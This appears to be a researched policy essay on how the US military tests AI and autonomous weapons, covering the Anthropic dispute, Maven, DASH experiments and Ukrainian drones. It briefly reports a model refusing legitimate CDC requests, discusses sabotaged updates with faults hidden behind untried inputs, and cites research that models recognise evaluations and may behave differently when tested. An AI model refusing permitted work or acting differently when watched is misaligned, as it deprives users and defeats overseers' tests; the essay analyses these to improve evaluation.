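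Test results don't always pass from one service to another either. Courtney imagines that the Air Force has certified software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and that the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would not have to accept the Air Force's evidence, or even read it. The services have no joint standard for how many trials are enough or which statistical methods are acceptable. The Navy would be right to run some new tests, since ships' turbines differ from aircraft engines, but starting again from nothing would waste the time of scarce testers.

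### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

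Anthropic's case for limits on weapons use was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the military operates. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

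The Pentagon held that the military decides how it fights, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to do that during a missile attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, similarly argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty in operations (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

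This worry has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. From a user's point of view, a model that refuses a legitimate request has failed, much like a missile that doesn't launch. However, Claude Gov was a different product, and its monitor could not block anything.

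The talks broke down on 27 February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Congress wrote the first to protect sensitive systems from sabotage by adversaries.

Courts have since reached opposite results on the two designations. On 27 August, the California district court struck down both the wider bans and the designation under the sabotage law. It ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedure, because Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written the risk assessment that the under secretary for intelligence was supposed to write. On 25 September, a federal appeals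 court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the majority rejected the retaliation claim. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. So one designation remains in force for now, but the other designation and the wider bans do not. The California court made clear that the Pentagon was always free to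 choose a different supplier.

The case produced unusually clear evidence about testing, although neither court had to decide whether Claude is good enough for an autonomous weapon. Before officials approve a new Claude model for operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate it by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its behaviour with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. This account comes from Anthropic's testimony, which the government did not rebut, and the court's description includes no pass mark and no example of a model that failed.

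The government eventually based much of its case on the risk that Anthropic would supply a sabotaged update. The California court found nothing in the Pentagon's records to explain why the Pentagon's own tests would not catch one. The tests might well miss it, because a saboteur could hide a fault that appears only with an input no tester tries. But every supplier's model has this problem, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than others of its kind. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who later voted with the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court hearing. That seems a better reason to test all such models more thoroughly than to exclude one of them.

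Anthropic's restrictions were a weak safeguard because they were only contract terms, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see whether users obeyed them. A supplier can also misjudge its own product. The Pentagon could fairly say that its testers should decide whether a model is reliable, especially since Directive 3000.09 would require tests of any autonomous weapon built on Claude. But "any lawful use" can include untested uses, because officials can waive much of the testing. Kane and Chaudhry see real problems in leaving such policy decisions to companies, but they argue that the Pentagon has a weaker claim to be the sole judge because it lacks the means to check what suppliers deliver.

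### The termination clause and the new suppliers

NSPM-11 made this kind of dispute riskier for suppliers. According to Crowell & Moring, agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can do so "for convenience", which normally means paying for work already done, or "for default", which treats the company as having failed to perform and can hurt its chances of winning other work.

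Warning testers about a weakness in a model does not restrict anyone's use of it, and the memorandum itself requires reliable AI, so the clause should not penalize companies for honest warnings. But a supplier that has watched the Anthropic dispute may prefer to give such warnings quietly, or to leave them out of the contract, where they would be binding. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by requiring every supplier to list known failures without attaching any limits on use.

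Since 1 May 2026 the Pentagon has allowed eight companies' leading models on its most secret networks, up from one. This makes it less dependent on any one supplier but gives testers more work. If each of the eight released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would have 32 models a year to evaluate, or about one every 11 days.

### New organisations for buying drones

Hegseth has also reorganised how the Pentagon buys drones. In the summer of 2026 he ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a larger body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

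Pentagon planners must discuss procurement powers for the Autonomous Warfare Command with Congress by 31 December 2026 and have the command partly working by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The planners believe that, if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

The command has not yet changed any testing rule. Giving it its own buying powers would bring the people who use drones closer to the people who choose them, which could make requirements more realistic. It would also put both groups under a commander whose mission is to build drones rapidly. The published milestones do not include an independent tester. Congress could add one when it considers the command's powers, or require the operational test office to oversee the command's larger purchases.

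A memo on counter-drone weapons, dated 5 November 2026, has a more immediate effect on approvals. It follows a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases. According to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. Recording delays is reasonable because slow approval leaves bases exposed, but Vincent mentions no matching record for officials who approve a weapon too soon. Many of these weapons would also fall under the base-defence exemption from the senior review.

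Under the corrected memo, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. The memo also omits a line about who would help to coordinate a "fielding review". That line named a particular deputy general counsel post, and according to a footnote, the change was made to remove references to that post, so the omission does not show that Hegseth abolished the review.

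### The cut to the operational test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office, the office best placed to examine all this independently, to drop work that no statute required and to cut its civilian staff at once. GAO found that its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Ten of the 15 restored posts went to the teams for space and strategic weapons and for cyber assessment. The team for land warfare, which would oversee the Army's anti-tank missile, fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five.

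Other published figures differ because they count different things. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a cut from about 94 staff to 46, but the 46 includes 15 people in uniform and one senior executive as well as 30 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* cites the same GAO audit but starts from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. GAO does not appear to have explained publicly why this differs from the 89 in its table, though the table may leave out part of the office. Depending on the count, the office initially lost half, two-thirds or three-quarters of its people. In every count, 30 civilians were to remain.

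The staff figures exclude contractors, who did much of the technical work. Hegseth's order ended contracts that employed 100 to 200 people, many of them at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that also held the office's test data. Stopping the institute's contract disrupted access to the data for about two months, according to GAO.

The Pentagon complained of delays and also argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. It said the change would return the office to the oversight role that Congress intended and show more trust in the services. Hegseth expected the change to save $300 million a year. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was both useful and "burdensome", that its scope had grown over the years, and that scaling it back might make sense.

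William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon buying under President Biden, disagreed. He told the magazine that the Air Force's own testers may lack the influence to get a fault fixed, whereas Congress and the press pay attention when the operational test office reports one. The Army's increasingly favourable assessments of the Sergeant York gun support his view. In a letter of 12 August, members of Congress who oppose the cuts complained that the Pentagon had still not provided any analysis to justify them (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

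### What the smaller office can oversee

The oversight list grew from 237 programmes in 2021 to 265 in 2024, then fell to 173 in 2025. The smaller office might still cope if the list shrank only because programmes that didn't need oversight were removed. Before the staff cut, the office had about three listed programmes for each authorised civilian post. Just after the cut it had nearly six, and by January 2026 about four, if the list stayed at 173. These ratios understate the loss of staff because they leave out contractors.

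According to GAO's account in Breaking Defense, programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, or because officials decided they no longer needed oversight. The last reason matters much more, since removing a cancelled weapon loses nothing. But without a public count for each reason, it is impossible to tell how far the office was setting priorities and how far it was short of staff. In their letter, the members of Congress asked what role the staff cuts played and whether military services or companies had helped choose which programmes to remove.

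Action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also worried that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. These are the opinions of people who had just lost colleagues, and do not prove that a faulty weapon reached troops. Such proof would be slow to appear, because a fault that testers miss may stay hidden until troops need the weapon.

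Congress has tried to limit the damage. Since December 2025 the law has required the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. In June 2026 the office was studying its own workload in response to questions from Congress.

### Who evaluates the AI itself

The operational test office was set up to examine weapons, which would limit it even at full strength. Kane and Chaudhry argue that it has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. Much of the work of testing these models has fallen to the Responsible AI team in the Pentagon's AI office. Kane and Chaudhry say that team began to build clearer testing processes in the spring of 2026, then lost people to a government buyout scheme and an order to return to the office, but they do not say how many left. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter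 AI safety, so it is sensible to make some allowance for his views.

The team is also awkwardly placed, because its evaluators work for the official the secretary will blame if adoption is slow.

Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide, as Khlaaf and West feared. This is hard to reconcile fully with the evidence that the Pentagon evaluates each new Claude model itself. Its staff may be running tests that suppliers designed, or they may have examined Claude more carefully than other models. Publishing the methods, even without the scores, would help settle the question. Even an honest supplier's score can mislead, because laboratory conditions are easier than real ones. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that can run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

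Congress ordered several remedies in the fiscal 2026 defence act, including a team to assess AI models, a protected environment for testing them, and a body to decide who oversees them. According to Kane and Chaudhry, none of the three existed by mid-August 2026, although all the deadlines had passed. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has set them up since. The act also calls for a defence AI institute at a university, for research and training rather than routine testing. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent test centres, partly outside the Pentagon, that would compare each new model with human analysts on classified data.

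### Does testing slow adoption?

Steckler, a former Army aviator writing for the Carnegie Endowment, lists testing requirements among eight barriers to the military's use of AI, alongside technical limits, culture, bureaucracy and industrial weakness. But he wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight, not eliminate them. He argues that gutting the test offices could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using AI, because they will use it widely only if they trust it.

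The published figures suggest that other barriers cause longer delays. Courtney puts the usual wait for an authority to operate at three to six months or longer, and Kane and Chaudhry say one can take 12 to 18 months. The Army may need a separate approval for each kind of network, so a tool that staff already use at headquarters may still lack permission to run in the field. New engineers wait most of a year for a security clearance. Speeding up these procedures would not require skipping any test of whether the software finds the right targets. Kane and Chaudhry recommend provisional security approvals for models that change often, with a separate performance test that nobody can relax.

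Steckler's case study is autonomous drones, for which testing may be a larger obstacle. A language model can answer thousands of test questions overnight, but a drone has to fly in bad weather and against jamming, and only a limited number of ranges allow this. More ranges and better simulation would help, but both cost money, and the Pentagon has lately been cutting funding for testing.

His argument about trust is harder to accept in full. A lack of good tests does not always hold adoption back, since commanders came to rely on Maven while the public evidence of its accuracy was thin and out of date. Users can see that the software is fast, but someone has to measure its error rate before they can know it.

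## Measured performance of AI systems and their operators

Measuring rare errors takes a surprising number of trials. Suppose the Army fires 30 anti-tank missiles on a range where buses drive among the tanks, and no missile hits a bus. A missile that hit a bus once in every 11 shots would still have about a 6% chance of passing that test. The Army could therefore say with 95% confidence only that its missiles hit buses less than about 10% of the time, and a rate close to 10% would be far too high for use near a road.

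### What a clean test proves

If a weapon fails with probability *p* on each shot, the chance of *n* independent shots without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5% and treat it as the upper limit on the failure rate. When *n* is large, the limit is close to 3/*n*. Testers need 299 trials without a failure to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100, and 2,995 to support fewer than 1 in 1,000. They need more trials if they decide beforehand to allow one or two failures.

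| Failures seen | Trials needed for "under 1 in 100" | Trials needed for "under 1 in 1,000" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

The trials have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one video of one bus are closer to a single trial than to 3,000, because whatever causes the image recogniser to make an error in one frame will probably cause an error in the next. The trials also have to resemble real use. Passing 2,995 trials in a desert supports the stricter claim only for deserts.

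The weapon must also stay the same. If the supplier retrains the recogniser every month, last month's trials describe software that troops no longer have, and repeating all 2,995 for each version would take about 36,000 trials a year. A computer can process that many stored pictures quickly, but no army could afford as many live shots. Stored pictures also lose their value as a test if engineers keep adjusting the recogniser until it passes on them. Testers may be right to argue that most of the old evidence remains valid after a small retraining, but that is an engineering judgement that the formula does not support.

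An enemy who adapts makes test results less reliable because he chooses the conditions the system faces. For example, a recogniser might misidentify 1 in 1,000 ordinary vehicles but about half of those under a certain netting. If the enemy put that netting on a fifth of his vehicles, the error rate would rise to about 10%. Thousands of trials without netting would not have revealed this weakness.

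### Maven's accuracy

The best-known measurements of American targeting software are far worse than 1 error in 100. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The tests probably took place before 2024, the year often given for them, because Bloomberg's report was already out by 29 February of that year, when OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reprinted its opening. The report opens with an exercise in the summer of 2020, in which the software picked out an old tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

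The published summary doesn't give the number of images or how long the analysts had to study them. Even if each side labelled only 100 unrelated images, a gap of 24 percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by luck, so the analysts probably were better. It is less clear what kind of mistakes the software made, because a score of 60% could mean that it found 60% of the tanks or that 60% of the things it labelled as tanks were tanks.

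Performance also varied with the landscape. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. If a test set contained nine Afghan scenes for every Philippine one, those models would score 66%, and a commander in the Philippines who relied on that figure would expect more than twice the actual success rate.

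Long after the United States began using Maven to support Ukraine, the software still produced ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed, which would be 1,000 in an area ten kilometres by ten. A percentage score on a set of labelled objects can hide this problem, because most of a real landscape contains no targets and the software can produce a false detection anywhere in it.

Maven did beat people at some tasks. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. That is a large advantage if it holds up, but the comparison rests on one clip, which was worth reporting because the analyst was slow.

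No newer comparison with human analysts seems to be public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* states that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since the corps's exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. Some improvement is very likely, because so much data and money have gone into the software since then. CSIS also estimates, by extrapolating from Palantir's growth claims, that the software has about 80,000 users, so a current error rate would be worth knowing. CSET recommends that the Pentagon send data and evaluation teams to the regional commands that use such software, and those teams could measure the error rate.

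Most of the published evidence is about speed and manpower. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study based on interviews and one visit to an exercise, reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The study gives no error rate for either cell. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision, even if all 20 worked separately.

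The Army used Maven despite the accuracy scores. In 2024, after the corps had adopted Maven, its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave the system a "C" and said officials would welcome anything that performed better, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

Testing did change the software. Probasco describes 90-day development cycles, each timed to fit an exercise, and some exercises ended with live fire at practice targets. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. This process is a good way to improve a product that an army has decided to keep, but it has no obvious point at which anyone would reject the product.

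### Plans written by software

The US Air Force has run more direct contests between people and software. In 2025 it held three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies and a military software team built tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets during an operation. In May 2026 a larger experiment, MASH, linked several tools.

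| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, mid-2025 | Battle-management decisions | About seven times faster with AI | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for given targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; people wrote 3 in 16 minutes | Officially "on par" with people, but some plans would not work |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plans that combine air, sea, space and cyber forces | Under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, against 48% of people's |
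| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, choose a response and write plans | One officer's team did five or six tasks in the time of one | No accuracy figures published |

In the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), one official rated the accuracy of the DASH 2 software as equal to that of people. But another, Major General Robert Claude, told reporters that not all the plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Both could be right if people also wrote some bad plans. The software's mistakes were subtle, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor in certain weather, and Claude concluded that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check the plans.

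Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, which may have involved a different tool, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of every 6,000 solutions would be invalid. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check all 6,000.

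DASH 3 gave the most striking result, which also needs the most careful interpretation. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, compares the best tool with typical human performance. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores tends to overstate its performance. If all seven teams' tools truly produced valid plans 90% of the time and the Air Force scored 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 97% by luck alone. This can't explain the whole gap between the best tool's 97% and the typical human 48%, but it is a good reason to want the other six scores.

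The human planners also worked under difficult conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that he had deliberately taken them outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone, including the software teams, received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the human planners tended to forget or misremember. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a real headquarters, someone would have to do that work during a battle, perhaps with many of the documents missing.

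All sides used unclassified stand-ins for real data because new software was not allowed on the secret networks. The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. This matters because Claude's example of a mistake in DASH 2 involved weather. The organisers did not see the software invent any answers in DASH 3, which is encouraging, though they had given it a fixed set of facts to work from.

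None of the tools went into service as a result of the experiments. Ohlund said that none was ready for planning staffs to use, and that writing options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. The Air Force therefore didn't face the choice between a bad result and a promised delivery date that the Sergeant York trials had created.

The later experiments have moved closer to real use but revealed less about accuracy. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the MASH data was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, 2026). MASH passed the output of one company's tool to another's, so errors could accumulate. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only 73% of the time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint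 C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* gives no accuracy figures for the latest DASH sprint either. The aim is now to move tools to classified networks once an experiment has "validated" them, but the Air Force does not appear to have published the score a tool would need.

### Boats and drones that failed their trials

Failures that cause collisions are harder to overlook. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California the previous month, and that another had hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix the software. Reuters also described an earlier accident in which a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsizing the boat towing it and throwing the captain into the water.

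In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes what is probably the same incident. In her account, the drone boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode, turned, and came towards the captain in the water. The testers stopped the trial and wrote new safety procedures. According to Reuters, the Pentagon also paused a contract with one supplier of control software. Neither step ended the Navy's plans for drone boats. The trial served its purpose by exposing a dangerous fault before the boats carried weapons into combat.

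Manson also reports that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones the Pentagon wants for a war in the Pacific. Engineers tried to adapt Maven algorithms, which were designed to find objects such as tanks in satellite images, to work with a drone's camera. They trained the algorithms on a large collection of images of Chinese ships. The algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and the developers demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. A few successes in a demonstration are weak evidence, because developers choose the conditions and can rehearse.

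The work then faltered. Algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit to different drones, and some manufacturers preferred their own software. Manson doesn't describe a tester who blocked the work. Two weapons she revealed, an attack drone launched from ships and an armed jet ski, continue under names that are no longer public. Technical difficulties seem to have delayed them more than any formal approval process did.

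Some officials told Manson they would accept weaker software at sea than on land. Once a war had started and civilian ships had had time to leave an area, they said, it might be enough for an algorithm to detect a ship without identifying it. This is a reasonable way to use software with known limits, because it restricts the weapon to conditions in which failing to identify a ship does less harm. It also means that whoever declares the area empty, rather than the software, must establish that no civilian ships remain, and a fishing boat with a broken radio would be in the same position as the bus.

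### The operational test office's report on 2025

An independent report on all these systems would be very useful. The nearest thing is the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which the operational test office (DOT&E) issued in March. Its table of contents lists ten department-wide programmes, including the F-35 and a healthcare records system. Maven, one of the most widely used pieces of American targeting software, is not among them or among the Army's programmes, so the report has no chapter assessing whether it is effective. This may be because Maven was not yet a programme of record in the period the report covers.

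The introduction and the resources chapter treat AI mainly as something testers need to get better at measuring. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* states that testers need more expertise in software integration and data analytics to collect enough data to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". The office planned to study the effect of recent job cuts across the Pentagon's test workforce. It also asked for a simulated range that could run an autonomous vehicle's real hardware or software in realistic conditions, and for permanent facilities where many unmanned vehicles could operate together safely. None of this shows that a particular AI system failed, and nothing in these chapters indicates that poor results kept one from troops.

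The office also wants to use more kinds of data, including contractors' tests and the use of early versions in the field. That could greatly increase the number of trials, which helps in measuring rare errors. But a contractor may have chosen easy conditions, and an early version is not the one troops will receive, so these trials can't be counted as equivalent to realistic trials of the final version.

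### Models that do many jobs

An average score can hide a general-purpose language model's poor performance on the one task that matters. A model that is right every time on nine tasks and half the time on a tenth averages 95%. An essay on the site The Republic of Agora (2025) argued that errors may become more frequent and more serious when people use AI in a new field such as war, and that the Pentagon had done little to understand these errors systematically. Ohlund, of the Air Force, said one cause is that language models may not have been trained on military jargon and acronyms.

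A model's answer can also depend on how the request is worded. Manson points out that language models tend to agree with the person asking. An officer who writes "confirm that this is a rocket launcher" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks what the object is. A test that uses only neutral questions would overstate how well the model performs with a commander who has already decided what the object is. Testers could easily check this by showing the model the same image several times, with wording that suggests different answers, and counting how often its answer changes.

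Models may also behave differently when a prompt reveals that it is a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by a large group of experts, found that this had become more common. If a model is more careful in what looks like a test, even thousands of trials without a failure may be weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

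How much this affects military models is unknown. The published evidence comes from civilian research, and there seems to be no public case of a model that passed a military evaluation and then behaved differently in service. Testers can reduce the risk by using real requests from staff, because a tidy scenario about an invented country is probably much easier to recognise as a test. The Pentagon reportedly tries to do something similar with prompts that resemble real tasks. Testers can also keep measuring a model after it enters service, which would be sensible anyway if the Pentagon replaces its models within 30 days of each new release.

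### Do people refuse what they do not trust?

In most current uses, an officer is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn studied how people handle advice from such software in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system and then change their answer.

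People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in their own ability, and a description of the adviser as highly competent also affected the results. The effect of that description complicates the hope that testing will make software safer, because a test certificate also presents a system as competent. Telling a crew that their recogniser has passed its tests may make them less likely to notice when it is wrong.

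The participants were members of the public answering a survey. A trained officer knows far more about aircraft and would have to live with having shot down a friendly one. Training may not always help, though, since the Patriot crews of 2003 had been trained to trust the system. The experiment is better evidence of how knowledge of AI changes people's behaviour than of how often a particular crew would make a mistake.

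Surveys of officers also cast doubt on the idea that distrust keeps bad weapons out of use. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at American war colleges in 2023 and found that they supported adopting AI-enhanced weapons they did not fully trust, which he calls a "trust paradox". This might be reasonable if they expected an enemy to have the same weapons. But distrust keeps a weapon out of use only if it leads officers to refuse it, and in these answers it often did not. What officers say in a classroom may also differ from what they do when they are tired and have a list of targets to clear.

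Maven's history offers some evidence of how military users respond to AI they don't trust. In its early years, General Mike Holmes, then head of Air Combat Command, said he was not yet willing to rely on it and compared it to a three-year-old whose parents still have to check his answers (Breaking Defense). *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from Manson's book that special operators in Somalia found the software useless in 2017 and disconnected it. This is the behaviour Horowitz would predict.

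The operators later changed their minds, with help from one of Maven's contractors. The software could sometimes find people and vehicles for them, and during one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong. The operators seem to have accepted it because it had become useful, which is a lower standard than being reliable. That standard is sensible for searching video, because a person can dismiss a false detection at a glance, while missing a gunman can get someone killed. A false detection can do much more harm if it feeds a list of targets.

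Users can also reject only the errors they notice. An early version of Maven labelled clouds as flying school buses, which was obviously wrong. The mistakes in DASH 2 were much harder to spot. As software improves, the obvious errors probably disappear first, so users' trust may rise faster than their ability to catch the remaining ones. Manson quotes an officer rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been right each time, but a count of his acceptances cannot show whether the software was good or he had stopped checking it.

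The DASH experiments also show how quickly trust can grow. Many operators were sceptical at the start of DASH 3 but became more confident as they used the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation, and that this made her trust the tools more. Treating a plan as a draft is a healthy habit, but it may not last, and a short experiment would leave many people with the small amount of knowledge that Horowitz and Kahn found most dangerous.

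A better test would measure whether operators catch errors, and it need not be expensive. Testers could plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the operators accept, along with how many good ones they reject. By the same arithmetic as before, operators would have to catch all 29 of 29 planted errors to support the claim that they miss fewer than 1 in 10. The planted errors would have to be as subtle as real ones, and the 29 catches would have to come from a range of officers, some of them tired. The operational test office plans to survey operators about their workload, fatigue and frustration, which is useful, but a survey will not reveal when an officer has accepted a wrong target without noticing.

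## AI in current wars: Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Testers try to imitate wartime conditions, such as tired operators and an enemy who adapts, but war itself leaves little time for careful trials. Ukraine, Israel and the United States have used AI to find, rank or follow targets in recent wars. They differ in how much anyone measured its performance before or during use, and in how much of that information became public.

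### From a Ukrainian workshop to the front

Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS. Most need a radio link to a pilot, which Russian jamming can cut. A typical AI module is a small computer that a workshop attaches to a cheap drone. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the module keeps the drone heading for it over the last few hundred metres if the link fails. Under Directive 3000.09 this would be a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target.

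Many developers start with Brave1, which the Ukrainian government set up in April 2023 to connect makers of military technology with the armed forces. Its experts assess proposals, and promising projects can get a grant, time on a test range and an introduction to a unit willing to try the product. Soldiers then use the product and tell the developer what went wrong.

Ukraine's defence ministry formally approves products through a procedure called codification. The ministry examines a product's documents and trial results, gives it a NATO-style stock number and admits it to service, after which state agencies can buy it. The government simplified the procedure for drones after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and makers can now complete it much faster than before. Codification does not appear to include a published maximum error rate for target recognition. Volunteers and charities can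 also give units drones that have not been codified, so the procedure restricts state purchases more tightly than it restricts which drones soldiers use.

Ukrainian units earn points for strikes they can confirm on video, and they can spend the points on equipment in an online shop that Brave1 runs. A maker whose drones keep missing can lose customers within weeks, whereas the American army kept ordering the Sergeant York gun for years after its early tests went badly.

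Software changes even faster. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management program, combines drone video, satellite data and other reports in one picture of the battlefield. Its developers have added features while units were fighting, including automated target recognition, with updates arriving in days rather than months, according to Kreps. She describes Delta as originally a top-down program under NATO sponsorship. CSIS traces it to a digital map that volunteers made in 2016 for soldiers in the Donbas and that grew one application at a time. The two accounts of its origins are hard to reconcile, but both describe developers responding quickly to what soldiers need.

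### What soldiers notice and what they miss

Battlefield use is a good test of whether a product works most of the time. Suppose a unit flies 50 drones with each of two guidance modules, one of which hits its target 60% of the time and the other 40%. The better module will score more hits in about 97 out of 100 such comparisons, so the unit can usually identify and drop the worse one without a statistician or a test range.

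Suppose the better module has a fault that makes the drone turn away from a tank and dive at a nearby ambulance once in every 1,000 flights. The unit has only about a 5% chance of seeing this in its 50 flights. If 100 units each flew 50 drones with the module, the fault would occur about five times, probably in five different units, and each might blame jamming or the pilot. Someone would have to collect the footage from all the units to see the pattern.

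Ukraine is better placed than most countries to measure how often its drones hit the wrong target, because its units already upload videos of their strikes. But they upload the videos to claim points, so they have no reason to submit one that shows a strike on the wrong object. Drones that lose their video link may leave no record at all, so Russia may not know how often its V2U drone picks the wrong target either.

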